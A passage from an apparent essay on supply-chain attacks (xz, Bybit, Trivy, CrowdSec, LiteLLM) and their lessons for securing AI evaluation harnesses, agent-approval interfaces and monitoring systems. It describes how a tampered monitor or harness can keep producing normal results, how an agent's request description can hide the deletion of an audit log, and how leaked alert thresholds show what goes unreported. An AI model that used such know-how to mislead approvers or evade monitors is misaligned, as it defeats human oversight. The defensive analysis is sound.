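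Within days, Debian's developers were arguing about the value of such a check in a mailing list thread, *Re: Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024). Vincent Bernat objected that if Debian had built from the repository, the attacker would have put the missing part there too. Another participant replied that more developers now build and test from the repository than from the tarball. Bernat is right that the check would not have stopped a determined maintainer, but it would have forced Tan to put the whole attack where the most people were likely to see it, which Tan had evidently taken some trouble to avoid.

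Auditing of release archives also has to be automatic. *Verified Reproducible Tarballs*, a blog post, says that poor auditing of these archives helped the attack succeed. It calls such auditing "hard and boring work for humans", who would do better to read the source itself. Otto Kekäläinen, a consultant, examined Debian's procedures in *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected with better Git and Debian packaging practices?* When he discussed it on the podcast Open Source Security (2025), the programme's summary called the attack nearly impossible to detect. That seems too pessimistic about this release, because comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the difference, but it may well be right about a maintainer who is willing to put the whole backdoor in the repository.

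### Where the second person comes from

All of this requires people, and xz had few. Przymus and Durieux count around ten active members in its chat channel. After the attack, two open source foundations recommended that a second developer review every change, even a maintainer's, "if possible". In 2023, xz's second developer was Jia Tan, so a two-person approval rule would have made the project more dependent on Tan and left Collin, who was already short of time, as the only check on Tan's work. Collin merged Jansen's feature himself, and he is also named on a change from late February 2024 in which a typo, apparently deliberate, disabled one of xz's security protections.

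So telling an exhausted volunteer to be more careful would not help much. The organisations that depend on the software are better placed to test it, since they have paid staff and the maintainer can't edit their tests. Freund worked for Microsoft, and the Valgrind errors came up at Red Hat. More testing also makes more work for the volunteer, because it produces more bug reports to answer. Companies that send fixes or money with the reports would reduce the pressure that made Tan's offer of help so welcome. Some such projects already get money, for example from Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, which the foundations would like other governments to copy.

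Offers of help will also become harder to judge. Tan appears to have used automatic tools to produce translations in more languages than one person is likely to know. Przymus and Durieux expect language models to make this sort of credibility easier to build, and they propose crediting automated changes to the tool rather than the person who ran it. That would help only when contributors admit to using a tool. Maintainers might do better to stop treating a long record of small, correct changes as evidence of good intentions.

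### Other attempts, and copies that stayed online

The two foundations published their warning on 15 April 2024, a little over two weeks after the disclosure. *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering* (Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam, 2024) describes a series of similar emails to the OpenJS Foundation, which supports widely used JavaScript software. The senders wanted the foundation to update a popular project to fix unspecified critical vulnerabilities, and to make them maintainers although they had done little for the project. The foundation gave them no access. It also saw a suspicious pattern at two projects it does not host, and it alerted their leaders and the US government's cybersecurity agency.

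Nobody has shown that the same people were behind these approaches, or that the senders meant to add a backdoor. The warning does show that the method is not hard to attempt. It also says that its own advice will not stop a persistent attacker of this kind.

The altered xz proved hard to get rid of. Developers often package a program with everything it needs in a container image, a ready-made file that other people download and build on. *Persistent Risk* (August 2025), by the security company Binarly, reported that 12 Debian images with the backdoor were still on Docker Hub, the largest public library of such images. Binarly found more than 35 in total when it included images built on top of those 12. It had checked only images based on Debian, and only a small part of Docker Hub's nearly 12 million repositories.

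Binarly asked Debian's maintainers to remove the images, but the maintainers left them up because they thought people should use current ones. The practical danger is small, because an attacker would need the secret key and a network route to a container running the login service. People who run tests in containers can use fixed identifiers to stop anyone from swapping an image, but those identifiers also keep a bad image in use until someone checks it.

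### What this means for evaluation harnesses

Like xz, evaluation harnesses are often open source. Inspect, for example, has a government body and more than 240 contributors behind it, which puts it in a much stronger position than a project with one unpaid volunteer. But a large group of contributors can still miss a backdoor. Przymus and Durieux found 19 active developers around xz during the final phase of the attack, most of them with long and credible histories, and none of them saw the backdoor in the test files. Contributors mostly look at the part they are working on, so the number of contributors matters less than how many people can approve a change and publish a release, and whether any of them can do both alone.

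Like xz, harnesses also contain a lot of material that nobody reads closely. A dataset may hold thousands of questions and target answers. The tests that check whether a scorer works usually sit in the same repository as the scorer, and the same maintainers control both. This is normal and mostly good practice, because it lets engineers find their own mistakes quickly, but it gives an outside evaluator no independent reason to trust the result.

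An evaluator can check new releases of its harness with fairly little work. Suppose it keeps 200 model answers that its own staff have graded by hand, stored where the harness's maintainers can't see or edit them. The current release agrees with the human grades on 190 of them. Before adopting a new release, the evaluator runs it on the same answers and finds that it agrees on only 168. The evaluator should keep the old release until someone outside the harness team has found out why. The maintainers will probably have an innocent explanation, and it will usually be true, but the evaluator should test it before accepting it. When Red Hat reported errors in xz, it received an explanation and a new version that fixed the errors but still contained the backdoor.

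A check like this catches changes in the scores, but it would have missed the xz backdoor, which left the compression working. It therefore also makes sense to record how long each release takes to run and which other machines it contacts, and to have somebody look into unexplained differences. METR and Apollo Research use Inspect, which puts them in roughly the position that Debian and Red Hat were in with xz. If each keeps a private set of graded answers, a bad release has to get past several organisations that its maintainers do not control. Relying only on the tests that come with Inspect would leave them all dependent on the same few maintainers.

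## Bybit: approvers shown a false transaction

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, after three people at the company approved the transaction that gave them access. Unlike in the xz case, where the trusted person was the attacker, Bybit's approvers were honest. They followed the company's procedure, but the web page showed them false information about what they were approving.

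### Three approvals through one website

Bybit kept much of its ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, in a cold wallet, which stores funds offline. It occasionally moved some to a hot wallet, which is connected to the internet. According to Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025), a transfer from the cold wallet needed valid signatures from three of six possible approvers.

Bybit collected these signatures with Safe, a free product from another organisation. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains how Safe normally works. One approver proposes a transfer on Safe's website and signs it. The website then shows the pending transfer to the other approvers, who sign in turn. Bybit's approvers signed with hardware wallets, small devices that hold a person's secret key. Once there are enough signatures, a program on Ethereum's public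 ledger checks that they came from the right people and carries out the transaction. The program cannot check whether those people understood what they were signing.

*A $1.5 billion hack* (Oman Observer, 2025), reprinted from the New York Times, blames Bybit's reliance on free software called Safe. It quotes an executive at Ledger, which sells a competing product, who considers Safe better suited to hobbyists than to large exchanges. He may be right, but a paid product would have had the same weakness if all the approvers had depended on its display.

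### One developer's laptop

The theft began at Safe. Four Pillars, a cryptocurrency research company, draws on Safe's own report for its chronology. On 4 February a Safe developer installed a program that looked like a stock investment simulator but contained malicious code. The intruders then stole the developer's session tokens, which let them into Safe's cloud account without passing the extra login check. They studied the system for almost two weeks, and on 17 February they altered the code of Safe's website.

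Other customers received the same altered code, but it did not target them, according to Ledger Insights' *Bybit crypto hack*. The website worked normally for them, so they had no fault to report, and the code stayed on the site for four days.

Bybit and Safe each had a reason to blame the other, but both accounts trace the attack to Safe's side. According to DL News, the security company Sygnia, which Bybit had hired, traced the attack to malicious code from Safe's infrastructure and found no sign of a break-in at Bybit. In Safe Foundation's *Statement by the Safe Ecosystem Foundation* (2025), the Safe team acknowledged that the attackers had come in through a developer's machine, but added that outside researchers had found no vulnerability in its source code.

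Safe's clean source code is little reassurance, because SolarWinds's source code was clean too. Safe failed to control the page it sent to its customers. Bybit needed three people to move its money, but one developer's stolen session was apparently enough to change what all three saw.

### What the approvers saw and what they signed

Bybit (2025) described the transaction as a scheduled move from the cold wallet to the hot wallet. Rivas and colleagues conclude that Safe's page showed the approvers this description, though they infer it from the altered code and did not see the screens. But the approvers signed an instruction to replace the program that governed the wallet. As NUS FinTech Lab explains, this gave the attackers control of the wallet. They needed no further approvals to empty it.

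The approvers' only other source of information was the hardware wallet's screen. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive and the last of the three to sign, admitted that he had not fully checked the transaction there, according to Blockworks' *Profiting from disaster*. Four Pillars reports that the screen showed him only "a lot of code".

Half an hour after Zhou signed, the chief financial officer phoned to tell him all the ether was gone. The attackers had taken about 400,000 ether, roughly three quarters of what Bybit held. Estimates of its value range from $1.4 billion to just over $1.5 billion. Five days later, the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributed the theft to North Korean activity that the bureau calls TraderTraitor. Other accounts use the broader name Lazarus Group.

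Bybit stayed in business by borrowing from other firms and drawing on its reserves. It says it absorbed the loss and customers' funds were unaffected. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* quotes a finance commentator who expected many customers to lose money. Zhou's statement that the company processed all withdrawals within 12 hours fits Bybit's account better, but both come from the company.

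### Why more approvers would not have helped

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several safeguards meant to back each other up. Suppose three reviewers must all approve a request, and each misses a harmful one 10 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it once in a thousand times (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Now suppose they all read the request on the same screen, and 1 percent of the time that screen shows a harmless request in place of a harmful one. All three will then approve, however careful they are.

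The chance that a harmful request gets through is then s + (1 − s) × pⁿ, where s is the chance that the screen is wrong, p is the chance that one reviewer misses the harm when the screen is accurate, and n is the number of reviewers. These invented figures give the following results.

| Reviewers | Harmful requests approved, accurate screen | Harmful requests approved, screen wrong 1% of the time |
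|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 1.0% |

Going from one reviewer to three helps a lot in both columns. Going from three to six makes almost no difference when the screen is unreliable, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the screen. Bybit's position was worse than the table suggests. An attacker who controls the screen decides when it is wrong and will choose the moment when a harmful request is on it. For that request s is 100 percent, and the number of reviewers no longer matters. (Even the middle column is probably optimistic, since a person who knows that two colleagues have already approved may look less closely.)

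A single break-in at Bybit's supplier was enough to deceive all three approvers. The intruders did not need to steal anyone's approval credentials, as attackers did in the later LiteLLM case. The first guesses about the theft show how easy it is to overlook a common cause like this. On the day of the theft, *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, suggested that the attackers had compromised several approvers' devices, which was reasonable because deceiving three people would seem to require three break-ins. It also cited two 2024 thefts, of $230 million from WazirX and $50 million from Radiant Capital, in which the attackers had manipulated what people saw when they signed.

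Bybit also had an AI system that looked for suspicious withdrawals, but it didn't stop the theft. Oded Vanunu of the security company Check Point told Communications of the ACM that a transaction obtained by deception may look normal to a system that searches for unusual patterns. The magazine adds that Safe's developer machine and website were probably outside the system's scope. The system was independent of Safe's page, but it looked for a different kind of problem.

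### Checking on a separate device

Approvers can guard against a false transaction by using a separate computer that does not share the suspect software. They enter the details of the intended transaction, such as the amount and the recipient, into a program on that computer, which calculates the transaction's fingerprint. They then compare this fingerprint with the one on the hardware wallet. If the website has substituted another transaction, the two fingerprints will differ, and the approver should refuse to sign.

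OpenZeppelin, a security company, offers a tool for this. Users can type in the details themselves or have the tool fetch them from Safe's service. Fetching them is less work but makes the check rely on Safe for its input, so typing them in seems worthwhile for a billion-dollar transfer.

A separate device is not enough if it runs the same software. A few days after the theft, Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommended that approvers sign on dedicated computers with limited connections. This protects well against malware on an approver's own machine, but even a new laptop would have loaded the altered page if it had opened Safe's website on 21 February. Trail of Bits also recommended a delay before funds can move, which could have helped Bybit only if someone had used the time to examine the pending transaction without relying on Safe's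 page.

Not every approver has to make the full check every time, because one person who finds a mismatch can stop the transfer by warning the others. Four Pillars suggests that approvers use different interfaces, so that a fault in one cannot deceive all of them. It also relays advice from Matt Gleason of the investment firm a16z to use verified local copies of an interface that cannot load outside code. Both ideas make the approvals more independent without adding approvers.

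### Approvers who cannot read what they approve

Safe now tells its users, "If you can't verify it, don't sign it." One objection is that most people can't verify it. Safe's guide asks them to check about ten fields on the hardware wallet and advises them to consult a technical person if one field has a particular value. Bybit had also approved a legitimate transaction of a similar type in January. Rivas and colleagues point out that the underlying data is not readable, so approvers could easily mistake the false transaction for the real one. They think designers should assume that people will approve things they don't understand.

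This objection is strong against any rule that tells approvers to read more carefully. It is weaker against comparing fingerprints, because a person can see that two strings of characters differ without knowing what either means. But the comparison only shows that the device is about to sign what the approver typed in, which is little help to an approver who doesn't understand a complicated transaction.

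Rivas and colleagues would rather simplify the wallet. Bybit mostly needed to make simple transfers, and a wallet that could do nothing else could have shown each one in plain words. It would also have had no function for handing over control in this way. They also suggest that Bybit could have run its own service to check each transaction against a fixed policy. Even a single rule, that the cold wallet may only pay the hot wallet, would have been enough to flag this transaction.

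In May 2026 a group that included the Ethereum Foundation launched a standard for wallets to show a plain description of each transaction. *Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026) presents it as a way to end blind signing, in which people approve data they cannot read. Unchained explains that anyone can submit a description, independent reviewers vouch for its accuracy, and each wallet decides which reviewers to trust. The reviewers are essential because a false description that every wallet accepted would deceive approvers just as Safe's page did.

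### What Safe and Bybit changed

Safe rebuilt its infrastructure, replaced its credentials and gave its developers new hardware. It also deleted all pending transactions and added warnings for transactions that would change who controls a wallet. These measures were necessary, but customers still depended on what Safe's website showed them, and many seem to have stopped using it for that reason. Before the theft, the website handled between 40 and 70 percent of all transactions from Safe wallets. Four Pillars put its share in March at 3 percent, though Safe had also suspended parts of the service for about a week.

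A later project moves the check away from the website. Safe Foundation's *Safe Launches Safenet Beta, Giving SAFE Token a Role in Network Security* (2026) announced a network of outside checkers that examine a transaction before the wallet can carry it out. The network's rules cover the kind of operation the thieves used against Bybit. In the trial version, an owner could override a refusal only with an additional approval and after a delay. This looks like a sensible compromise, since the delay applies only to transactions that failed a check.

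The full version started in October 2026, and Safe Foundation describes it as less dependent on any single checker. The checkers may be less independent than that suggests, because the six organisations that ran the trial included Safe Labs and Gnosis, and Safe was formerly called Gnosis Safe. Checkers who apply the same written rules will also all miss an attack that the rules don't cover.

Bybit says it completed nine security audits within a month and introduced more than 50 new measures. According to Bybit's *The Billion-Dollar Heist and What It Means for Crypto Security* (2025), security experts now supervise each authorisation from start to finish. Bybit doesn't explain in the release what those experts look at. If they watch the same screen as the approvers, they add little protection.

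In a similar theft in April 2026, attackers took $285 million from Drift, a cryptocurrency trading platform. The analysis company TRM Labs, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), found that the attackers had persuaded approvers to sign hidden authorisations in advance. Drift had also removed a delay that might have given it time to react.

### Approving an AI agent's actions

People who approve an AI agent's actions can be in much the same position as Bybit's approvers. Suppose a coding agent asks for permission to "remove temporary files", but the command would also delete part of an audit log. The wording in the approval window may come from the agent or from an interface that someone has altered. If three engineers approve the request in that window, they have all relied on the same description. It would be safer for one of them to see the exact command on a separate device, taken directly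 from the system that will run it.

Nobody can run a separate check on every request, because a busy agent may make hundreds in a day. A developer could exempt a short list of simple, reversible actions. Requests that change the rules for later requests, such as those that give an agent new permissions or switch off an alert, deserve the most care. The Bybit transaction was of this type, because it moved no money itself but let the attackers move all the money afterwards.

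Evaluation dashboards raise the same problem. If three managers read on a dashboard that a model gave dangerous answers in 2 percent of tests, their agreement does not make the figure more reliable. Someone outside the dashboard team can recalculate it from the stored answers, using another machine and separately written code, and read a sample of the answers. That would expose a faulty dashboard, but not a harness that had stored the wrong answers.

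An audit log of the Bybit approvals would have shown three genuine signatures from the right people. An investigator would also need to know what the signers saw on their screens to understand why they signed. Approval logs should therefore include a copy of what each person saw, stored where the interface's developers cannot change it. The intruders at Safe removed their code from the website about two minutes after the theft. A copy survived because the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had saved the altered site two days earlier.

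## Trivy: a security scanner that stole credentials

Trivy is a free program that checks software for known security flaws. In March 2026 attackers published altered versions that stole credentials from the machines they ran on while still producing ordinary scan results. A separate check could have exposed the false information on the page that deceived Bybit's approvers, but checking Trivy's results more carefully would not have revealed the theft.

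### Why a scanner can reach so many secrets

Aqua Security, which sells security products, maintains Trivy as an open source project. Trivy lists the components of a piece of software and checks each one for known flaws. It can also search for unsafe settings and for passwords left in the code.

Most users add Trivy to a workflow, a series of steps that a server runs automatically when, for example, an engineer proposes a change. According to Legit Security's *The Trivy Supply Chain Compromise* (2026), thousands of build systems run Trivy on every proposed change, merge and deployment. BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later* (2026) counts more than 10,000 workflows on GitHub that use trivy-action, the ready-made component for adding Trivy to a workflow.

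The same workflow often goes on to publish the software, so the machine that runs it may hold tokens for the code repository, the cloud account and the site where customers download releases. Trivy needs few of these tokens, but it runs on the same machine. *Trivy Compromised a Second Time* (Sharma, 2026) explains that GitHub limits the exposure by loading only the secrets named in the workflow, plus one token that every workflow gets. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warns of riskier setups, some of them common, that give the scanner control of the host's container service, which amounts to control of the whole machine.

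### From the first theft to the second wave

BoostSecurity, a security company, found a weakness in Trivy's workflows in November 2025. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers exploited a misconfiguration in those workflows in late February 2026 and stole a privileged token. BoostSecurity counted at least 33 workflows across Aqua's open source projects that used the token, so stealing it gave access to many repositories. Whoever held the token made Trivy's main repository private and deleted most of its past releases.

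Sources disagree about who stole the token. Sharma blames an autonomous bot called hackerbot-claw, which submitted a change to the project on 28 February. But according to a timeline that Trivy's lead maintainer compiled from audit logs, reproduced by the blogger Stéphane Robert, somebody used the token about 15 hours before the bot's submission. BoostSecurity suspects that a different account stole it first, which seems more likely given this timeline.

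Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but it missed some. On 19 March the attackers used their remaining access to publish an altered release, Trivy 0.69.4, through the project's own release system. They also redirected 76 of the 77 existing version labels for trivy-action, and all seven for setup-trivy, which installs the scanner, to altered content. A workflow that specifies version 0.34.2 of trivy-action gets whatever content that label points to. Workflows that had relied on the same version for years therefore ran altered content the next time they started, with no new version number to attract attention.

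The Trivy team's official advisory on GitHub, *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), gives the exposure times.

| Component | What the attackers did | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy 0.69.4 | Published an altered release | About 3 hours on 19 March |
| trivy-action | Redirected 76 of 77 labels | About 12 hours on 19 and 20 March |
| setup-trivy | Redirected all 7 labels | About 4 hours on 19 March |
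| Trivy 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 on Docker Hub | Published altered images | About 10 hours on 22 and 23 March |

Aqua writes that its team identified and contained the attack at about 20:38 UTC on 19 March, but it had not fully contained it by then. Docker reports that at 03:26 the next morning, after Aqua's first clean-up, the attackers again pointed Docker Hub's "latest" label at altered content, and some of the redirected labels stayed in place until about 05:40. On 22 March the attackers used separate Docker Hub credentials to upload the two further versions. They also made internal Aqua repositories public, and these actions confirmed to Aqua that they had regained access. BoostSecurity had already listed such Docker Hub credentials among the secrets that the altered build could reach on 19 March, so the attackers may well have collected them then.

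InfoQ (2026) reports that the attackers also interfered with warnings by deleting earlier disclosure discussions and flooding other threads with spam. In one of the deleted threads, users had been comparing notes on the new release. When someone opened a replacement, 47 accounts posted bland praise in it within 12 seconds, by BoostSecurity's count. In the xz case, warnings went to the attacker because the attacker was the maintainer. Here, a maintainer's stolen token had much the same effect. The team behind an oversight tool should have a way to warn users that doesn't depend on the tool's own accounts.

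The malicious code was labelled as the work of TeamPCP, a known criminal group. Aqua thinks this is plausible but notes that the label could be a false flag. According to Microsoft (2026), the campaign reached KICS, a scanner from the security company Checkmarx, on 23 March and the AI software LiteLLM the next day.

### Normal results from an altered scanner

The altered trivy-action ran the attackers' code first and then the genuine scan, so, in Aqua's words, users "see the expected output and may not notice anything is wrong". On compromised machines that it was monitoring, Microsoft also saw workflows finish successfully and produce the results their operators expected. An operator could have confirmed that the scan had run, reported no errors and even found a flaw planted as a test, without discovering the attackers' code.

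The European Commission, one of the victims, received an altered version of Trivy through its normal software updates, according to CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions. On 19 March the attackers obtained a key to one of the Commission's cloud accounts. CERT-EU is highly confident that the key came from the Trivy attack, because the dates match, the malware looked for that type of credential, and the Commission was running an altered version at the time.

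The Commission's security staff noticed the breach on 24 March, five days after it began, when they received alerts about unusual activity in the cloud account and a surge in network traffic. The attackers copied about 92 gigabytes of compressed data relating to websites of up to 71 clients of the Commission's hosting service, including names, email addresses and some email content. An extortion group published the data on 28 March. CERT-EU found no sign that anyone had altered the websites.

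The Commission's alerts concerned what the thieves did with the key, while Sharma's company, StepSecurity, detected the theft itself. Its software records which machines each step of a workflow contacts and flags any that are new. At k8gb, an open source project, it showed every Trivy step contacting an address that had never appeared in an earlier run. StepSecurity sells this software and so has an interest in the story, but its results for open source projects are public.

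Running a second scanner on Trivy would probably not have helped. The attackers stole the access needed to publish Trivy and, as Docker points out, exploited no flaw in its code. A scanner that looks for known flaws therefore had nothing to flag in the version they published.

### Pinning a tool to its exact content

Users can protect themselves against redirected labels by pinning, which means requesting a tool by the fingerprint of its content.

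Two evaluators might both use version 2.4 of a scoring tool. The first specifies "2.4" in its settings, and the second specifies the fingerprint of the tool's content, shortened here to 5d2a. An attacker then moves the label 2.4 to altered content whose fingerprint is e07f. On its next run, the first evaluator executes the altered tool even though its settings haven't changed. The second still gets the original content, or, if the attacker has deleted it, an error that is inconvenient but prompts someone to investigate.

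Pinning protected most of the Trivy users who had done it. According to the Trivy team's advisory, anyone who requested Trivy's container images by fingerprint or had pinned trivy-action to a genuine version from after 9 April 2025 was safe. Earlier versions of trivy-action fetched setup-trivy by its label, so they could bring in an altered copy of setup-trivy even when users had pinned trivy-action correctly.

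Automatic updates can also defeat a pin. k8gb used a program that proposes newer versions of its dependencies, and it proposed moving the pin to an altered version of trivy-action. The workflow then ran on that proposal. BoostSecurity adds that the attackers themselves pinned a fake component in Trivy's release process, where the pin looked like good practice. A pin guarantees only that the content stays the same, so somebody still has to establish that it was good in the first place. Docker recommends checking provenance attestations, where they exist, to do this.

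GitHub has a feature that locks a release against later changes, and it protected Trivy 0.69.3 and the one label of trivy-action that the attackers did not change. Aqua offers a second explanation for that label, which is that it already pointed to the code the attackers were using as their starting point. The feature locks a release in whatever state it is in at the time, so after the attackers redirected the other labels, GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the altered versions, and Aqua could not reuse the old names when it cleaned up.

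Pinning works well combined with a short wait before adopting new releases. Trivy 0.69.4 was available for about three hours, so a user who waited a day before installing any release would have avoided it. The same wait would not have protected Orion's customers, because the backdoor in Orion went unnoticed for about nine months, and waiting also delays fixes for urgent flaws.

### Replacing every credential at once

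The March attack was possible because Aqua did not revoke all the old credentials at once after the February theft, as the Trivy team explains in its advisory. Replacing them took a few days, during which an attacker with one working token could have copied the new secrets as Aqua created them.

For example, a company has three credentials, and an intruder has stolen the first, which can read the store where the company keeps the other two. On Monday the company replaces the second and third, and the intruder copies the new ones from the store. On Tuesday it replaces the first. The company's records now show that it replaced all three credentials, but the intruder has two of the new ones.

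BoostSecurity suspected a simpler mistake, that nobody had replaced the original token. It published that view while it was still investigating. The Trivy team's explanation came later, but the team says only that the attacker "could have" kept access in the way it describes. Either way, the defence is to revoke every credential before issuing any replacement, as Docker advises victims to do.

This advice is unpleasant to follow because everything that relies on those credentials stops working in the meantime. For an AI developer, that could include the monitoring system, and the developer would then have to pause its agents or let them run unwatched. Pausing them is clearly better, but managers will accept it more easily if they agreed to it before an emergency. The developer also needs an up-to-date list of its credentials and where it uses them, which is hard to put together during an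 incident. Short-lived tokens, such as METR's five-minute ones, reduce the problem because a stolen copy soon expires. Aqua says it is moving away from long-lived tokens.

### The version Aqua built separately

Aqua also includes Trivy in a commercial product, and it reports no indication that the attack affected that version. According to Aqua, the commercial version has its own repositories, build systems, secrets and signing systems, which the stolen token could not access. Aqua also says that it deliberately keeps the commercial version behind the open source release and reviews new code for security before adding it, and that it never added version 0.69.4.

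Both reasons are fairly convincing, but the assurance comes from Aqua, which has an interest in keeping its customers. Aqua hired the security firm Sygnia to help investigate and said on 1 April that the investigation was nearly final. The attackers reached some of Aqua's internal repositories on 22 March, so the separation evidently didn't cover everything the company owned.

By contrast, Homebrew, a popular service for installing software, accepted Trivy 0.69.4 within 90 minutes of an automated proposal, after basic tests but no human review, according to BoostSecurity. BoostSecurity believed that Homebrew then distributed the altered program. The Trivy team disagrees, because Homebrew compiles Trivy from source and the attackers had added their code during Aqua's build. If the team is right, Homebrew's separate build protected its users for the same reason that a separate build would have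 exposed the tampering at SolarWinds.

### CrowdSec's copied code

On 17 September 2026, a second security vendor, the French company CrowdSec, confirmed that someone had copied its private source code in May (CrowdSec, 2026). It had learned of the theft from outsiders only the day before. CrowdSec makes software that detects attacks on servers, and its users pool their detections into a shared list of addresses to block.

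The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026) covers the fuller report that CrowdSec published a day after its first statement. The thief copied about 170 repositories on 22 May through the account of an employee who had just left. CrowdSec had kept his access open so that he could finish some work, and it believes the TanStack supply chain attack had compromised his laptop. The token left no trace in the logs CrowdSec could check. CrowdSec first said that no names had leaked, but later reported that the leak included the email addresses of 83 users and the details of 51 potential investors.

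TechTarget's *CrowdSec breach exposes security blind spots in developer access* (2026) concludes that disabling a departing employee's login isn't enough if developer tokens keep working. That is good advice, though CrowdSec had left the access open on purpose.

The code of CrowdSec's security tool was copied, but CrowdSec says nobody changed it. The copy revealed how many detections it takes to put an address on the blocklist. CrowdSec thinks manipulating the list would still be too expensive, and it can change the thresholds. The developer of an AI monitoring system should also be ready to change its alert thresholds after a leak, since anyone who has read the thresholds knows what will go unreported.

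The TanStack attack also reached Grafana Labs, which makes widely used monitoring software. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the incident was limited to the company's GitHub environment and did not reach customers' production systems.

### A monitoring system that still raises alerts

A monitoring system altered the way Trivy was would still raise an alert for every planted sample, and an altered harness could score every privately graded answer correctly while copying the evaluator's tokens. Normal output is therefore no evidence that the tool is intact. Attackers who want to keep their access have good reason to keep the tool working, because an engineer will soon investigate a scanner that fails.

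That evidence has to come from outside the tool, either from a comparison of fingerprints or from a record of the machines the tool contacts. A monitoring system normally needs to contact only a short, stable list of machines, so the developer can block all others and report any attempt to reach them to someone outside the tool's team. This is harder for an evaluation harness, which may have to let a model under test browse the web, but the harness can run the model in one environment and keep its own credentials in another.

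Restricting build systems' cloud credentials to the minimum they need, as CERT-EU recommends, also limits what a compromised tool can steal. The key that the attackers took from the European Commission carried management rights over other cloud accounts, which is far more access than checking software for known flaws requires.

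## LiteLLM: a release approved with two stolen credentials

LiteLLM is an open source program that passes requests to many companies' AI models. Attackers published altered versions of it twice in 2026. In March they probably used credentials that the altered Trivy had collected. In October an unidentified attacker put an altered version through LiteLLM's own release process, which required one engineer to start a release and another to approve it. The attacker used two stolen tokens to complete both steps.

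### What passes through LiteLLM

Companies that host AI models expect requests in different formats. LiteLLM lets a program write all its requests in OpenAI's format and translates them for more than 100 models. It can also retry a failed request or send it to another host. An organisation can run LiteLLM as a gateway that carries all its staff's requests, much as Middleman carries those from METR's evaluations.

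An evaluation harness that tests models from several companies needs this translation too. Its developers can write it themselves or rely on shared software such as LiteLLM. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) summarised an analysis by Daniel Hnyk that found 2,337 packages depended on LiteLLM in March. The figure doesn't show how many were evaluation harnesses. An evaluator may also have LiteLLM installed without knowing it. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) warned that some people had received it through another dependency, such as a framework for building AI agents. To check, an evaluator has to list everything its harness installs, including the dependencies of its dependencies.

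An honest mistake in shared software can also reach everyone who uses it. Between 4 and 10 July 2026, two versions of LiteLLM moved some of the instructions in requests from Claude Code before passing the requests to Amazon's hosting service. LiteLLM reports that the answers were still correct. But the change stopped the service from reusing text it had already processed. The customers who complained were spending two to three times as much per day, and this increase revealed the mistake. If the change had made the answers slightly worse at the same price, an evaluator might well have blamed the model.

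Some organisations use LiteLLM as an oversight tool, because it sells a version of its gateway with audit logs and controls on who may use which model. The two attacks are therefore confirmed breaches at a maker of AI logging software. In March 2026 LiteLLM also disclosed that, with certain custom filters, its spending logs could expose users' credentials in plain text to administrators.

### Two altered releases in March

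LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy to check the program for known flaws. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, lists three weaknesses that made this check dangerous. LiteLLM hadn't pinned Trivy to a specific version, every build step shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived credentials for publishing releases, which the altered scanner could read.

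On 24 March, five days after the attack on Trivy, attackers bypassed LiteLLM's release process and uploaded two altered versions directly to PyPI. LiteLLM says it believes the two attacks are linked. The official security advisory, reproduced in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (Schaumann, 2026), presents the link as established.

Sources differ on how long the two versions were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes. Hnyk used 46 minutes and counted 46,996 downloads in that time. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads. Both counts work out at roughly 800 to 1,000 downloads a minute, so they differ mainly on when the downloads stopped. PyPI's figure is probably more reliable, since PyPI runs the package library and quarantined the files. Despite its 40-minute estimate, LiteLLM warned anyone who had installed or upgraded the package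 in a window of more than five hours. The download counts don't measure the number of victims, because an automated build system may download the same version many times a day.

Callum McMahon of FutureSearch reported the altered release after his computer ran out of memory. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, the malware kept launching copies of itself, which its makers had not intended. As with xz, a flaw in the malware helped expose the attack.

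*LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in August that the releases from the March attack might have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations. Australian police have since charged two men who they allege belong to TeamPCP, the group that investigators linked to the attack.

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March. Dholakia and Jaff planned to run tests, security scans and publishing in separate environments, replace the long-lived credentials with short-lived ones, and sign releases so that users could check where they came from. These are good defences against a thief who uploads a file from outside, but they were much weaker against the October attacker, who worked from inside. LiteLLM says its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the altered version.

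### From a leaked key to an altered release

Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, give the company's final account of the October attack. On 27 May LiteLLM accidentally published a configuration file that contained the master key to its Agent Platform, an experimental system in which AI coding agents proposed changes to software. Staff quickly spotted the mistake, overwrote the file and noted that the exposed keys needed revoking, but nobody revoked the master key.

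It still worked on 10 October, four and a half months later, when the attacker used it to enter the platform. There the attacker found the token that the agents used to submit their proposals to GitHub. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave its holder control of every repository.

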